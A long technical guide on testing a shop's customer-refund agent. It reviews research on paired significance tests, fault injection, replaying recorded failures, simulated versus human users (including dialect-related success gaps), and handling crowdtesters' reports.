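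Kübler and colleagues compared three ways to combine results from several sets of questions. Pooling all the questions worked best when a change made the model worse on all the sets. Testing the largest drop worked best when only one set was affected. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values, came between the two. They suggest flagging a model if any of the three tests is significant, although this could raise the false-alarm rate to up to 15%.

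### Comparing the same scenario in both versions

Differences in difficulty between scenarios make it harder to see whether the agent has changed. A paired test removes this problem by comparing the old and new versions on each scenario.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of McNemar's 1947 test. It compares the number of questions that only the old version got right with the number that only the new version got right, and ignores the rest. If the new version is no worse, each question it counts is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. Suppose the new refund agent fails 12 scenarios that the old one passed and passes three that the old one failed. A fair coin would give 12 or more heads in 15 tosses only 1.8% of the time, so the new version is probably worse.

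Kübler and colleagues applied their tests to compressed versions of language models, which are cheaper to run. One compression method lowered the small Llama model's accuracy by 0.79 points, and the chance of such a result without a real decline was about 1 in 59,000. They also count a 0.29-point drop in a larger model as significant, but the evidence for it is weaker, with p-values between 0.025 and 0.076 on the three tests. Each comparison used more than 20,000 questions, far more than the shop could afford to run with an agent.

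Pairing saves more runs when the scenarios differ more in difficulty. In the earlier example where differences in difficulty accounted for 60% of the variation, a paired comparison of average success rates would need 60% fewer runs. If every scenario had the same success rate, pairing would not reduce the number of runs needed.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) applied paired tests to OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. The agents attempted each task three times in each setting. The paper's McNemar test counts the tasks that an agent solved all three times in one setting but not in the other. Many tasks will differ in this way by chance. If the refund agent has a 90% chance of passing each scenario on each run, and each scenario is run three times per version, two identical versions will differ on about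 20 of the 50 scenarios, with ten gains and ten losses on average. Only an imbalance between gains and losses is evidence of a change.

Their second test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, also counts partial changes, such as an increase from one success to two. It ranks the changes by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases. The table gives some of their results, with an asterisk for those they report as significant.

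| Change | Agent's model | Success in a single run | Consistently solved tasks, gains minus losses | Average change in successes out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic output | Qwen | 32.9% → 29.3% | −20* | −0.108* |
| Deterministic output | OpenCUA | 22.6% → 25.9% | +20* | +0.097* |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | Claude | 70.2% → 67.5% | −20* | −0.080* |
| Clearer instructions | Kimi | 50.8% → 55.5% | +9 | +0.141* |
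| Plan based on earlier runs | Claude | 73.1% → 71.3% | −15* | −0.055* |

The same change can help one model and hurt another. Deterministic output made Qwen less reliable and OpenCUA more reliable, and plans based on earlier runs helped GPT-5 but initially hurt Claude. So if the shop switches models, it should retest instructions that worked well with the old one. The second test is useful because clearer instructions gave Kimi more successes without making many more tasks fully reliable.

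Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues test each result for statistical significance at the 5% level. Their main tables contain 48 tests, so two or three would look significant by chance even if none of the changes had any effect. They report many more significant results than that, but any one of them could be a false positive.

### Leaving out scenarios that never change

A question that both versions always get right costs money to run but adds no information to a McNemar test. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and removed the 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining questions still included 86–89% of those whose results changed when they compressed the model.

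Dropping scenarios that the agent always passes is risky for the shop, because a new version can fail them. For example, if somebody deletes the identity rule from the instructions, an agent that has never refunded a stranger might start doing so, and the shop could miss this if it had dropped the identity scenario to save money. The shop should run such scenarios less often rather than drop them.

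*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied this trade-off with a data-analysis agent that has tens of thousands of monthly users. One run of the agent's 519-question benchmark took about three hours. The study used 287 earlier runs to design shortcuts and 287 later ones to test them. The most accurate method chose each question based on the agent's previous answers. With 200 questions, its estimate of the full score was off by 1.03 points on average. Reusing old verdicts for questions with stable results was less accurate. The most aggressive version of this method ran about a fifth of the questions and was off by 7.36 points on average.

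The team adopted a simpler method, a fixed selection of questions ranging from easy to hard. With 100 questions, its average error was about 2.65 points. She and Lin measured how well each method recovered the overall score and the ranking of runs, but not how many regressions it missed. A selection can estimate the average accurately and still omit the one question that the new version gets wrong.

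### Testing AgentAssay's claims

Bhardwaj also tries to get more information from each run. AgentAssay turns a trajectory into a "behavioural fingerprint", 14 numbers that describe things like which tools the agent called, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and whether it recovered from errors. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of the old and new versions.

The experiments covered five models and three kinds of task (online shopping, customer support and programming). The 7,605 trials cost $227 in total. The main comparison used four of the models and gave these results.

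| Method | Average trials per check | Reported power |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials, pass rate only | 100 | 0% |
| Sequential test, pass rate only | 22 | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | 86% |
| Full system, using saved trajectories | 0 | 94% |

Bhardwaj concludes that sequential testing saves 78% of the trials and that fingerprints detect changes that pass rates miss, but every agent in this comparison passed every trial. The sequential test took 22 trials each time because it clears a version fastest when every trial passes. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the test would take an average of 54 trials, as calculated above, and save a little under half.

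The 0% power is equally misleading. No pass rate fell, so the first two methods correctly reported no regression. The 86% measures how often the fingerprints detected a change in behaviour, which is not necessarily a change for the worse. If an update makes the refund agent look up the order twice before paying, its fingerprint will change, but the customer will still receive the correct $80. The amount of change can also be a poor guide to whether a version is worse. Among the compressed models that Kübler and colleagues tested, one changed the verdict on 8.7% of questions with no measurable loss of accuracy, while another changed 9.0% and was clearly worse.

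The full system needed no new trials because it used only saved trajectories. A new version has no saved trajectories yet, so this method can't be used to check whether it is worse, as Bhardwaj acknowledges in the theoretical part of the report. The claimed saving of 100% is therefore irrelevant to regression testing.

One independent researcher wrote AgentAssay, and its experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation. The trials were also short, averaging 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model. The shop can still use the three verdicts and Wald's test because they rest on well-established statistics. It could use fingerprints to decide which trajectories to read, but it should not block a release because of them.

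### Introducing faults on purpose

*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) reports the kind of experiment that AgentAssay lacks. It describes a release gate, which is an automatic check that can block a new version, for systems that handle support tickets. The researchers deliberately damaged the system's instructions and ran 60 cases from each of two sets of tickets. When they removed key safety rules, the share of cases that followed the policy fell by 97 points in one set and 93 in the other. A subtler change to where the system sent tickets reduced that share by 8 and 2 points. The gate blocked the damaged version every time.

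The 2-point drop is less convincing because it amounts to about one case in 60. A gate that is triggered by such a small difference will also block many versions that are no worse. The researchers would need to run unchanged versions through the same gate to find out how often this happens.

The shop could delete the 30-day rule from a copy of the instructions and check whether the late-return scenarios fail, then test two identical copies against each other and count the false alarms. Bhardwaj suggests introducing other faults, such as removing a tool, substituting a weaker model or cutting off part of the conversation.

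The shop will tend to invent faults that its scenarios already cover. Anthropic spent several weeks testing the line that limited answers to 100 words and found no regression. It tried a broader set of tests only after users complained, and one of those tests showed a 3% drop. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix all three problems because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. Its tests had also missed the bugs of 2025. *Anthropic*, Willison's blog post about those bugs, quotes the company's explanation that this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The shop could therefore release a new version to a few customers first, or ask outside testers to try it with requests that are not among the 50 scenarios.

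### Replaying a recorded failure

Once a tester or customer finds a failure, the shop will want to make sure it doesn't return. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that turns the recording of a failed run into a regression test. The tool saves the input and output of every step whose result might vary, such as a model call, a tool call or a decision about what to run next. In a full replay, each of these steps returns its saved output. In a cut-point replay, the developer chooses some steps to run again with new code, while the others return their saved output.

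One of their six examples is an agent that confused the order number with the refund amount. Suppose a customer has order 4417 and the agent tries to refund $4,417. The developer adds a limit to the refund tool. The test then works as follows:

1. The model's first output, with the request to refund $4,417, comes from the recording.
2. The refund tool runs anew, with the limit in place.
3. The agent's next step, in which it responds to the tool's result, also runs anew.
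4. The test passes if the tool blocked the refund.

The other five failures were an invoice in the wrong currency, an order for 1,000 shares instead of about $1,000 worth, an email to too many people, a payment to a substituted account and the deletion of a live file. In all six cases, the test failed with the original code, passed with the corrected code and passed after a harmless edit. A test that replayed every step could not distinguish these versions because it never ran the refund tool or its equivalent.

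Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than". Cut-point tests caught 51 of them, including every one that allowed the original unsafe action. Another 110 made no difference to the recorded case, and the remaining 31 affected only details that the tests were designed to ignore. But each recording covers one input, so a limit that stops a $4,417 refund could still let through a wrong refund of $95.

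Replay works here because the fault is in ordinary code, which does the same thing each time it receives the same input. Replay cannot show whether the agent would make a better decision today. If the shop rewrites the instructions to explain the difference between an order number and a price, the replayed request will still be for $4,417, because the model produced it under the old instructions. Chawla and Koul's experiments do not test new decisions either, because even the steps that ran anew used a simple program that always gives the same output in place of the model.

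The shop could run the real model from just before the mistake, with a test copy of the payment system. The result would then vary from run to run, and the agent might take different steps. Chronicle stops with an error if a replayed step occurs more or fewer times than originally, but it can miss a change in the order of steps.

When a tester gets the agent to refund the 40-day-old shoes, the shop can therefore make two tests from the recording. The first replays the recording to check that the refund tool now rejects late returns, which takes only one run. The second makes the same request in a new scenario to measure how often the agent still tries to issue the refund, which takes as many runs as measuring any other success rate.

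## Choosing testers, simulated users and test conditions

The shop's scenarios specify what each customer wants, but a person or a program still has to play the customer by answering the agent's questions and reacting when it refuses a refund. The shop can hire people for this through a crowdtesting platform, or it can use a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to act as the customer. τ-bench uses simulated users, so its published success rates come from conversations between two language models.

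Crowdtesting is usually promoted for its variety. Yu, Ling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM* that crowdworkers bring different devices, regions, knowledge and habits, which helps them trigger bugs that other testing misses. Devices matter a great deal for a mobile app because it runs on the customer's phone, but the refund agent runs on the shop's servers and receives the same text whatever device the customer uses. Testing on thousands of devices might reveal a phone on which the chat window hides the send button, but that is ordinary app testing. Devices would matter more if the agent took phone calls or examined photos of damaged shoes. For an agent that reads text, the important differences are in what customers write, what they leave out and how the agent's tools behave that day.

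### Rewording, tool faults and changed formats

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured how well agents cope with several of these differences. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA supplied 165 questions that require web searches, files and calculations. τ-bench supplied the 26 airline tasks that remained after an audit found errors in the rest. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 if the model allowed that setting.

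Their measure of outcome consistency is

C_out = (1/T) × Σ_t (2p̂_t − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂_t is the share of runs that succeed on task t. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An airline agent that approves the same refund request in three of five attempts scores only 0.04. Agent A, which passes every scenario 80% of the time, has a true consistency of 0.36, while Agent B has a consistency of 1.

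Unlike pass^k, this measure gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every time, so it means little without the success rate. It also overstates consistency when there are few runs. With five runs per scenario, Agent A would score 0.49 on average because of chance variation. Even so, all 15 models had low consistency. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

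For the rewording test described earlier, the measure of prompt robustness is

R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc_0, 1)

where Acc_0 is the success rate with the original requests and Acc_para is the rate with paraphrases. An agent that passes 90% of the original requests and 72% of the reworded ones scores 0.8. The paraphrases imitated the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. One version of a question about the population of Paris ended with "latest census pls".

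Rabanser and colleagues used the same kind of ratio for two other disturbances. In one test, software interrupted tool calls with a probability of 20%, most often with a timeout or a server error. In the other, it renamed data fields and changed formats, so a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. Most models scored close to 1 on both tests, so rewording showed the differences between models more clearly.

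Rewording caused large drops mainly on GAIA, while most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues explain that a customer-service agent has a small set of valid actions, which limits the damage from a misreading, whereas a GAIA agent may run a completely different web search. This is encouraging for the refund agent, although 26 tasks are too few to detect a loss of a few points. The τ-bench agent also received the reworded instructions through a simulated user, which may have softened the change in wording.

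The high scores under tool faults provide little evidence about what the refund agent would do if the payment system stayed down for an hour. In the published pseudocode, the software that causes a fault also retries the call up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 10.5% of faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would outlast the retries, so a fault would reach the agent on about 2% of all calls. An agent that made ten calls would encounter no faults in 81% of its runs.

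The researchers list several other limitations. They used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and relied on an LLM judge to find safety violations. Their choice of measures was partly subjective. Testing at temperature 0 may overestimate the reliability of agents that need a higher setting to perform well. Their format changes did not include bigger disruptions, such as a reorganized database or a new version of a tool.

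The agents' confidence ratings also matter to a shop that wants its agent to pass difficult cases to an employee. On τ-bench, most models' ratings separated successes from failures no better than chance, so the shop could not rely on those models to notice their own mistakes. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

Software can introduce tool faults and format changes far more cheaply than a crowd can. Human testers are more likely to be useful for providing variety in how customers write and behave, if language models cannot imitate it well.

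### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated users with people. They recruited 451 people aged 18 to 80 in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Of these participants, 89% reported English as their main language. Each participant read a customer's instructions, chatted with an agent that ran on GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey. Three people played the customer in each of 165 airline and retail tasks. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers with the same agent.

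The simulated users were wordier and more polite than people. The table compares the participants with GPT-4o, one of the 31 simulators.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

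In one retail task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, answered in full sentences and explained that it did not remember the order number. The simulated customer finished in three turns, while the human needed eight. People complained more directly when the agent made a mistake, while simulated users tended to apologize and suggest something else.

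To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues scored each type of behaviour with the formula

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate. For polite phrases, GPT-4o scores 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48 out of 100. They combined such scores into four measures of behaviour and averaged these with two others, one for how closely the agent's success rates matched and one for how closely the survey answers matched. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall score, 76.0. When the researchers compared groups of human participants with one another in the same way, the score was 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers.

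The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with a simulated user. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", because simulated users volunteer information and stay cooperative. The agent succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people than with real people. These four did not behave especially realistically, so Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions.

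Some of the gap between people and simulators may come from participants' role-playing mistakes rather than their greater realism. A participant who misreads an instruction can make the agent fail a task that a real customer would have explained correctly. The researchers used GPT-5 to screen out conversations with poor role-playing. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected six of the 40 that a researcher considered good. If it tended to reject the most erratic participants, the remaining ones would look more like simulators than real customers do.

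Simulated users are also poor at rating the agent. On a three-point scale of how human-like the agent seemed, GPT-5.1 rated it 1.11 points higher than people did. Human ratings cannot replace a check of the database, though. People considered the task completed in 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check. Errors in the answer key may explain some of these cases, but the participants also did not know what the final database was supposed to contain. For example, a customer who expects an $80 refund may be satisfied with $95, even if that amount is wrong.

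### Which customers the simulators resemble

Customers also differ from one another. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India and Kenya through Prolific, and in Nigeria through snowball sampling, in which participants recruit others. Each group they compared had about 40 people. Every participant attempted four of 18 τ-bench retail tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o.

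First, the researchers varied only the model that played the customer, using all 115 retail tasks. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, a difference of almost 9 percentage points. Each figure is the average of three runs with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain.

They then compared people with GPT-4o as the simulated user. To choose the 18 tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o in both roles and picked three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%. They measured the mismatch with

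ECE = Σ_i w_i × |s_i(human) − s_i(simulated)|

where s_i is the agent's success rate at difficulty level i and w_i is the share of the human conversations at that level. An ECE (expected calibration error) of 15 means that the success rate with simulated users was wrong by an average of 15 percentage points.

The error across all US participants was 15.1 points. Most of the errors cancelled out in the overall success rate, which was 45.2% with people and 50% with simulated users. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulated user but succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

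The gap on the hardest tasks partly results from how the researchers chose them. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row. The agent would therefore tend to do better in any new test on tasks picked because it had failed them five times, even with the same simulated user. This does not explain why the agent did worse with people on the tasks with a 60% success rate.

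The next table shows the results for participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group that the researchers recruited in all four countries. The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
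| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant. Each group provided only about 27 conversations per difficulty level, and a sample that small would add several points to the calibration error even if the simulator were perfect.

The difference between the two US dialects is better established. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of the Standard American English speakers' requests and 39.4% of the AAVE speakers'. After adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English. Among people over 55, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with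 AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with Standard American English speakers. Dialect and race were perfectly correlated in this sample, so the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. It also used an agent model from 2024, and a newer one may do better.

Testing with a simulated user that resembles only one group of customers would not reveal such a difference. The refund agent might pass 90% of the test scenarios and still serve some customers much worse than others.

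Human testers also make mistakes that cause conversations to fail. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. Some of the testers' mistakes are realistic, because customers also misunderstand questions and forget to mention things. Others occur only in tests, such as overlooking half of the written instructions. The shop has to read the failed conversations to tell these apart.

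### Whether a simulated user follows its instructions

A simulated user can also fail to follow its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent. Its 375 tasks come from newer versions of τ-bench and cover telecoms, airlines, retail and banking. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 listed what the simulated user must do or avoid, based on that user's instructions, and later graded the conversations against the list. A conversation counts as faithful only if the simulated user satisfies every item, and the fidelity score is the share of faithful conversations. A typical list has five or six items, so a simulated user that satisfied each one 97% of the time would score about 84%.

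Jain and Sandhu tested seven simulators with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.5. The results for five of them were as follows.

| Simulated user | Cost per conversation | Agent's success rate | Faithful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $0.006 | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | $0.014 | 64.4% | 59.9% |
| Gemma-31B | $0.018 | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | $0.056 | 79.6% | 86.4% |
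| Sonnet-4-6 | $0.184 | 78.4% | 77.8% |

The choice of simulator changed the agent's success rate by up to 15.2 points. Each task ran only once per simulator, but a gap that size across 375 tasks is too large to be due to chance alone. Sonnet 4.6 cost ten times as much as Gemma but followed its instructions less often.

Checking only whether the agent passed would miss many of these faults, because the simulated user had broken at least one instruction in 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. One simulated telecoms customer opened with a name and phone number, although the instructions said to wait. Giving information early hardly changed the agent's success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. If the refund agent has stopped asking for order numbers,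 simulated customers who always supply them without being asked will hide the problem.

Other faults in the simulated user directly affected the result. The agent's success rate was about 51 percentage points lower when the simulated user abandoned its goal or stopped too early. A team that blamed the agent for those failures would be trying to fix the agent when the fault was in the simulated user.

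Jain and Sandhu measure how well simulated users obey their instructions, which is different from realism, since some real customers do put everything in their first message. Their scores also depend heavily on one language model's verdicts, and a single person checked a sample of them. In the telecoms tasks, they compared the verdicts with a record of what the simulated user had done. The user skipped a required action in 54 conversations, and in 23 of those the model still marked every item on the list as passed. The true fidelity scores are therefore probably a little lower, at least for telecoms.

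### Simulated users with personalities

An obvious remedy for uniform simulators is to give them personalities. Yu and colleagues built an automated tester for mobile apps this way. They examined 1,500 records of real crowdtesting sessions and described each tester by three traits:

- whether they worked through the app in order or jumped around
- whether they concentrated on buttons, text fields or the main functions
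- whether they typed short, long or invalid text

These traits can combine in 18 ways, and nine of the combinations accounted for 95.4% of the sessions. Each of the nine became a persona in the instructions for a language model that operated the app.

Each persona had five 20-minute sessions on each of 15 apps. Sessions with the same persona followed similar paths, and different personas explored different parts of the app. Together, the personas triggered more crashes and functional bugs than the same system did without personas in an equal number of sessions. In an alarm-clock app, a methodical persona changed the type of an alarm that was switched off, after which the alarm could not be reopened or deleted.

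This is good evidence that personas add variety to tests of ordinary apps, but it does not show that they can imitate customers talking to an agent. The nine personas also leave out the least common combinations of traits, although unusual behaviour is one of the main benefits of using a crowd.

*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. The system, built at PayPal, scores each simulated customer from 0 to 1 on five personality traits and turns the scores into instructions. A customer with low agreeableness and high neuroticism, for example, is confrontational and emotional. In one test, an agent's success rate on the same task was 50% with one type of customer and 100% with another. However, the whole customer-support experiment had only 19 conversations across five tasks, so this difference could easily be chance.

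Attempts to make simulators more like real customers have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors. Over 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among real people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% among real people, and the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

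Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated user a typical name and a home city from each country. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 points for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. Telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the error for AAVE speakers by 4.9 points but increased it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4 points. Some of these changes may be noise, because each figure is based on few conversations. The shop can still use personas to produce a wider range of conversations, but it has no basis for substituting a simulated Kenyan customer for a real one.

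### Cost, speed and repeatability

The case for simulators is strong when the shop needs many runs. At the prices in Jain and Sandhu's study, simulating the customer in 500 conversations would cost about $9 with Gemma and $92 with Sonnet 4.6, plus the cost of running the agent. Participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study needed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, so people would need 73 to 83 hours for 500 conversations. At an assumed $15 an hour, that would cost $1,100 to $1,250 before the platform's fees. Simulated conversations can also run in parallel and overnight, whenever somebody changes the instructions.

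Simulated users are also more repeatable. If the shop tests the old version of its agent with one group of people and the new version with another, the second group may simply be more patient. A simulated user can use the same model and instructions both times. Its replies will still vary, but the shop can average over many runs.

This works only if the simulator stays the same. If the shop switched its simulated customer from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, the refund agent might appear to improve by 9 points without having changed. The shop should use a fixed model version, keep the simulator's instructions unchanged, and rerun the old agent whenever either must change.

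An overly cooperative simulated customer inflates the estimate of an agent's success rate. It distorts a comparison between two versions of the agent less, because both versions benefit. The comparison can still be wrong if the new version is worse at something the simulator never tests, such as handling one-word answers.

### Test accounts for refunds

The agent must not move real money or change a real person's order, whoever plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues gave each participant a fictional customer with an invented email address, and the agent worked on τ-bench's simulated database. Agarwal and colleagues use simulated payment and shopping apps that track balances and orders. Their system checks each action, records how it changes the data and compares the final state with the goal.

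The shop can build something similar from a copy of its order system. Each run needs its own fictional customer, with an order for $80 shoes and a test card that the real payment network does not accept. The refund tool should behave as it does in the live system, except that it sends the money to a simulated account. Emails to customers and messages to the warehouse should go to a test inbox. After each run, a program saves the final state and the trajectory, then restores the original data.

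Separate accounts also stop one tester's refund from affecting another tester's run. Each account needs a label that links the tester's report to the right trajectory. Testers should never enter their own names, addresses or card numbers, so the platform has to give them everything the agent might ask for.

The test system should also include the faults that customers encounter. The shop can make the payment tool time out as often as the live one does, then run extra tests in which the tool stays down for the whole conversation. Because the money is simulated, the shop can safely find out whether the agent pays twice after a timeout.

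Realistic names, prices and order histories make the test more like the conversations the agent will have with customers, although accounts with names like "Test User 7" would be easier to set up.

### Dividing the work between simulators and people

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. For the refund agent, this could work as follows.

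1. **Run every scenario with simulated users.** Use two models from different developers as the customer, with five runs each. This gives the ten runs per scenario that the shop already planned. If the success rates differ widely between the two simulators, read the trajectories before trusting either figure.

2. **Check the simulated users.** Look for customers who gave away information early, invented facts or stopped before the agent had finished. Apply the same rules to passed and failed runs, because removing only the failures would inflate the success rate. Repeat the faulty runs and record how many there were.

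3. **Give a sample of the scenarios to people.** Choose about 12 that cover every type of request and a range of difficulty. Sixty testers with four conversations each would provide 20 conversations per scenario and take 35 to 40 hours in total. If the agent succeeds about 80% of the time, this measures its success rate on those 12 scenarios to within about 5 points.

4. **Recruit testers who resemble the customers.** A crowd from one country, or one made up mostly of professional testers, may write very differently from the people who buy the shoes. Sixty testers are too few to compare groups. Reliably detecting a gap like the 11 points between the two US dialects would take about 300 conversations from each group.

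5. **Compare the two success rates on the same scenarios.** If the agent does noticeably worse with people, read the failures and separate the agent's mistakes from misread instructions. Use the human results to estimate how the agent will treat customers, and keep the simulators for comparing versions. When two versions are close, have people test both and see whether the ranking holds.

6. **Let people depart from the script.** Once they have finished their assigned scenarios, ask testers to make requests of their own with the same test accounts. They might try to return one shoe, or ask for a refund on a gift somebody else bought. Each new failure can become a scenario that simulated users repeat.

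After the crowdtest, the shop can save the testers' opening messages, with their permission, and use them to start simulated conversations, so that at least the first message comes from a person. A simulated user still has to write the replies, because they depend on what the agent says. The shop should repeat the tests with people after a major change, such as a new model, because evidence that a simulated user behaves like people with one agent may not hold for the next.

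## Handling testers' reports and deciding when to stop

Testers who make their own requests will report failures that none of the shop's 50 scenarios produced. In an ordinary crowdtest, the manager rejects reports of failures they can't reproduce, merges duplicates and closes the test when testers stop reporting new bugs. All three steps have to change when the software fails only some of the time.

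### A wrong refund that happens in 5% of runs

Suppose the agent refunds the 40-day-old shoes in 5% of runs, and 20 testers each make the request once. The chance that at least one of them receives the refund is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

In more than a third of such crowdtests, no tester would see the fault. There is a 38% chance that exactly one tester sees it and a 26% chance that two or more do, so the manager will often have only one report of it.

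The manager then tries to reproduce the failure. If it occurs in 5% of runs, the chance of missing it in n independent runs is 0.95^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it again, this must fall to 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4. The manager therefore needs 59 runs.

| Attempts | Chance of seeing the wrong refund again |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 59 | 95% |

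A manager who gives up after three attempts will reject this correct report 86% of the time. Three clean attempts are also very weak evidence that the tester was wrong. If the manager initially thinks it equally likely that the tester misread the conversation and that the agent has this 5% fault, three clean attempts lower the probability of a real fault only from 50% to 46%. After ten it is 37%, and after 59 it is 5%.

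"Cannot reproduce" is therefore not a sound reason to reject a report about an agent. If the shop saved the trajectory, the manager can look up whether the agent issued the refund. Further runs with a simulated user can still help measure how often the failure happens. If all 59 runs are clean, the failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. The manager should record that limit and keep the report open.

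More runs won't reproduce a failure if they leave out the condition that caused it. For example, the agent may refund the old shoes only when the customer also has a more recent order and the agent confuses the two delivery dates. A developer who tests an account with one order will never see this failure.

### What a report has to contain

A good report about an ordinary app describes the device and the steps. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Assessment of Crowdsourced Testing Reports via LLMs*, give an example from a finance app in which a tester could not register an account. The report lists the Android version, the emulator and its memory, two preconditions, six numbered steps, the expected result and a screenshot. In a bad report, the tester writes that the system cannot log in, gives the environment as "Android Phone" and attaches no screenshot.

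For the refund agent, even a report as thorough as the good example would leave out most of what a developer needs. A report on this agent should contain at least the following.

| Item | What to save | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Every message, tool call and tool result | It proves that the failure happened and shows where the agent went wrong |
| Version | The model version and settings, and the versions of the instructions, tools and scaffold | Runs on another version may have a different failure rate |
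| Account state | The customer's orders, delivery dates and earlier refunds, as they were before the conversation | The agent's decision may depend on any of them |
| Time | When each step happened, with the time zone | It can link the failure to an outage or an unannounced model update |

Whether the agent failed at all can also depend on the time. A tester who requests a refund late on day 30 may reach a server in another time zone where it is already day 31.

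Testers see only the chat window, so the scaffold should automatically save all of this for every conversation under the test account's label. It has to copy the account before the conversation starts, because afterwards the account already contains the wrong refund. With this copy, the shop can start any number of new runs from the same state, or replay the recorded failure to test a change in the refund tool.

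The tester still has to explain what seemed wrong and what they expected, preferably citing the policy clause they had in mind. The trajectory may show that the tester was mistaken, for instance because the agent refunded a different pair of shoes that arrived 12 days ago. Such a mistake is a good reason to reject a report, but failing to reproduce the problem in three attempts is not.

### When duplicates measure a failure rate

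Once a manager knows that an app crashes on a certain screen, another report of the same crash adds little. *iSENSE* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) examined the 218 crowdtests from Baidu's platform described earlier and counted every report after the last new bug as waste. On average, these reports accounted for 32% of the spending.

With an agent, duplicate reports can show how often a failure happens. Suppose six testers report that the agent refunded the 40-day-old shoes. If 20 testers made the request, the failure rate is about 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 54%. If 200 made it, the rate is about 3%, with an interval from 1% to 6%. The manager receives the same six reports either way, so the shop cannot calculate the rate unless it also logs the sessions in which the agent correctly refused.

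The shop should also count the failures with its own database check, because testers will miss some. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people recognized roughly 30% of failures. If testers noticed only 30% of the wrong refunds, a 5% failure rate would look like 1.5%, and the chance that at least one of 20 testers reports the fault would fall from 64% to 26%.

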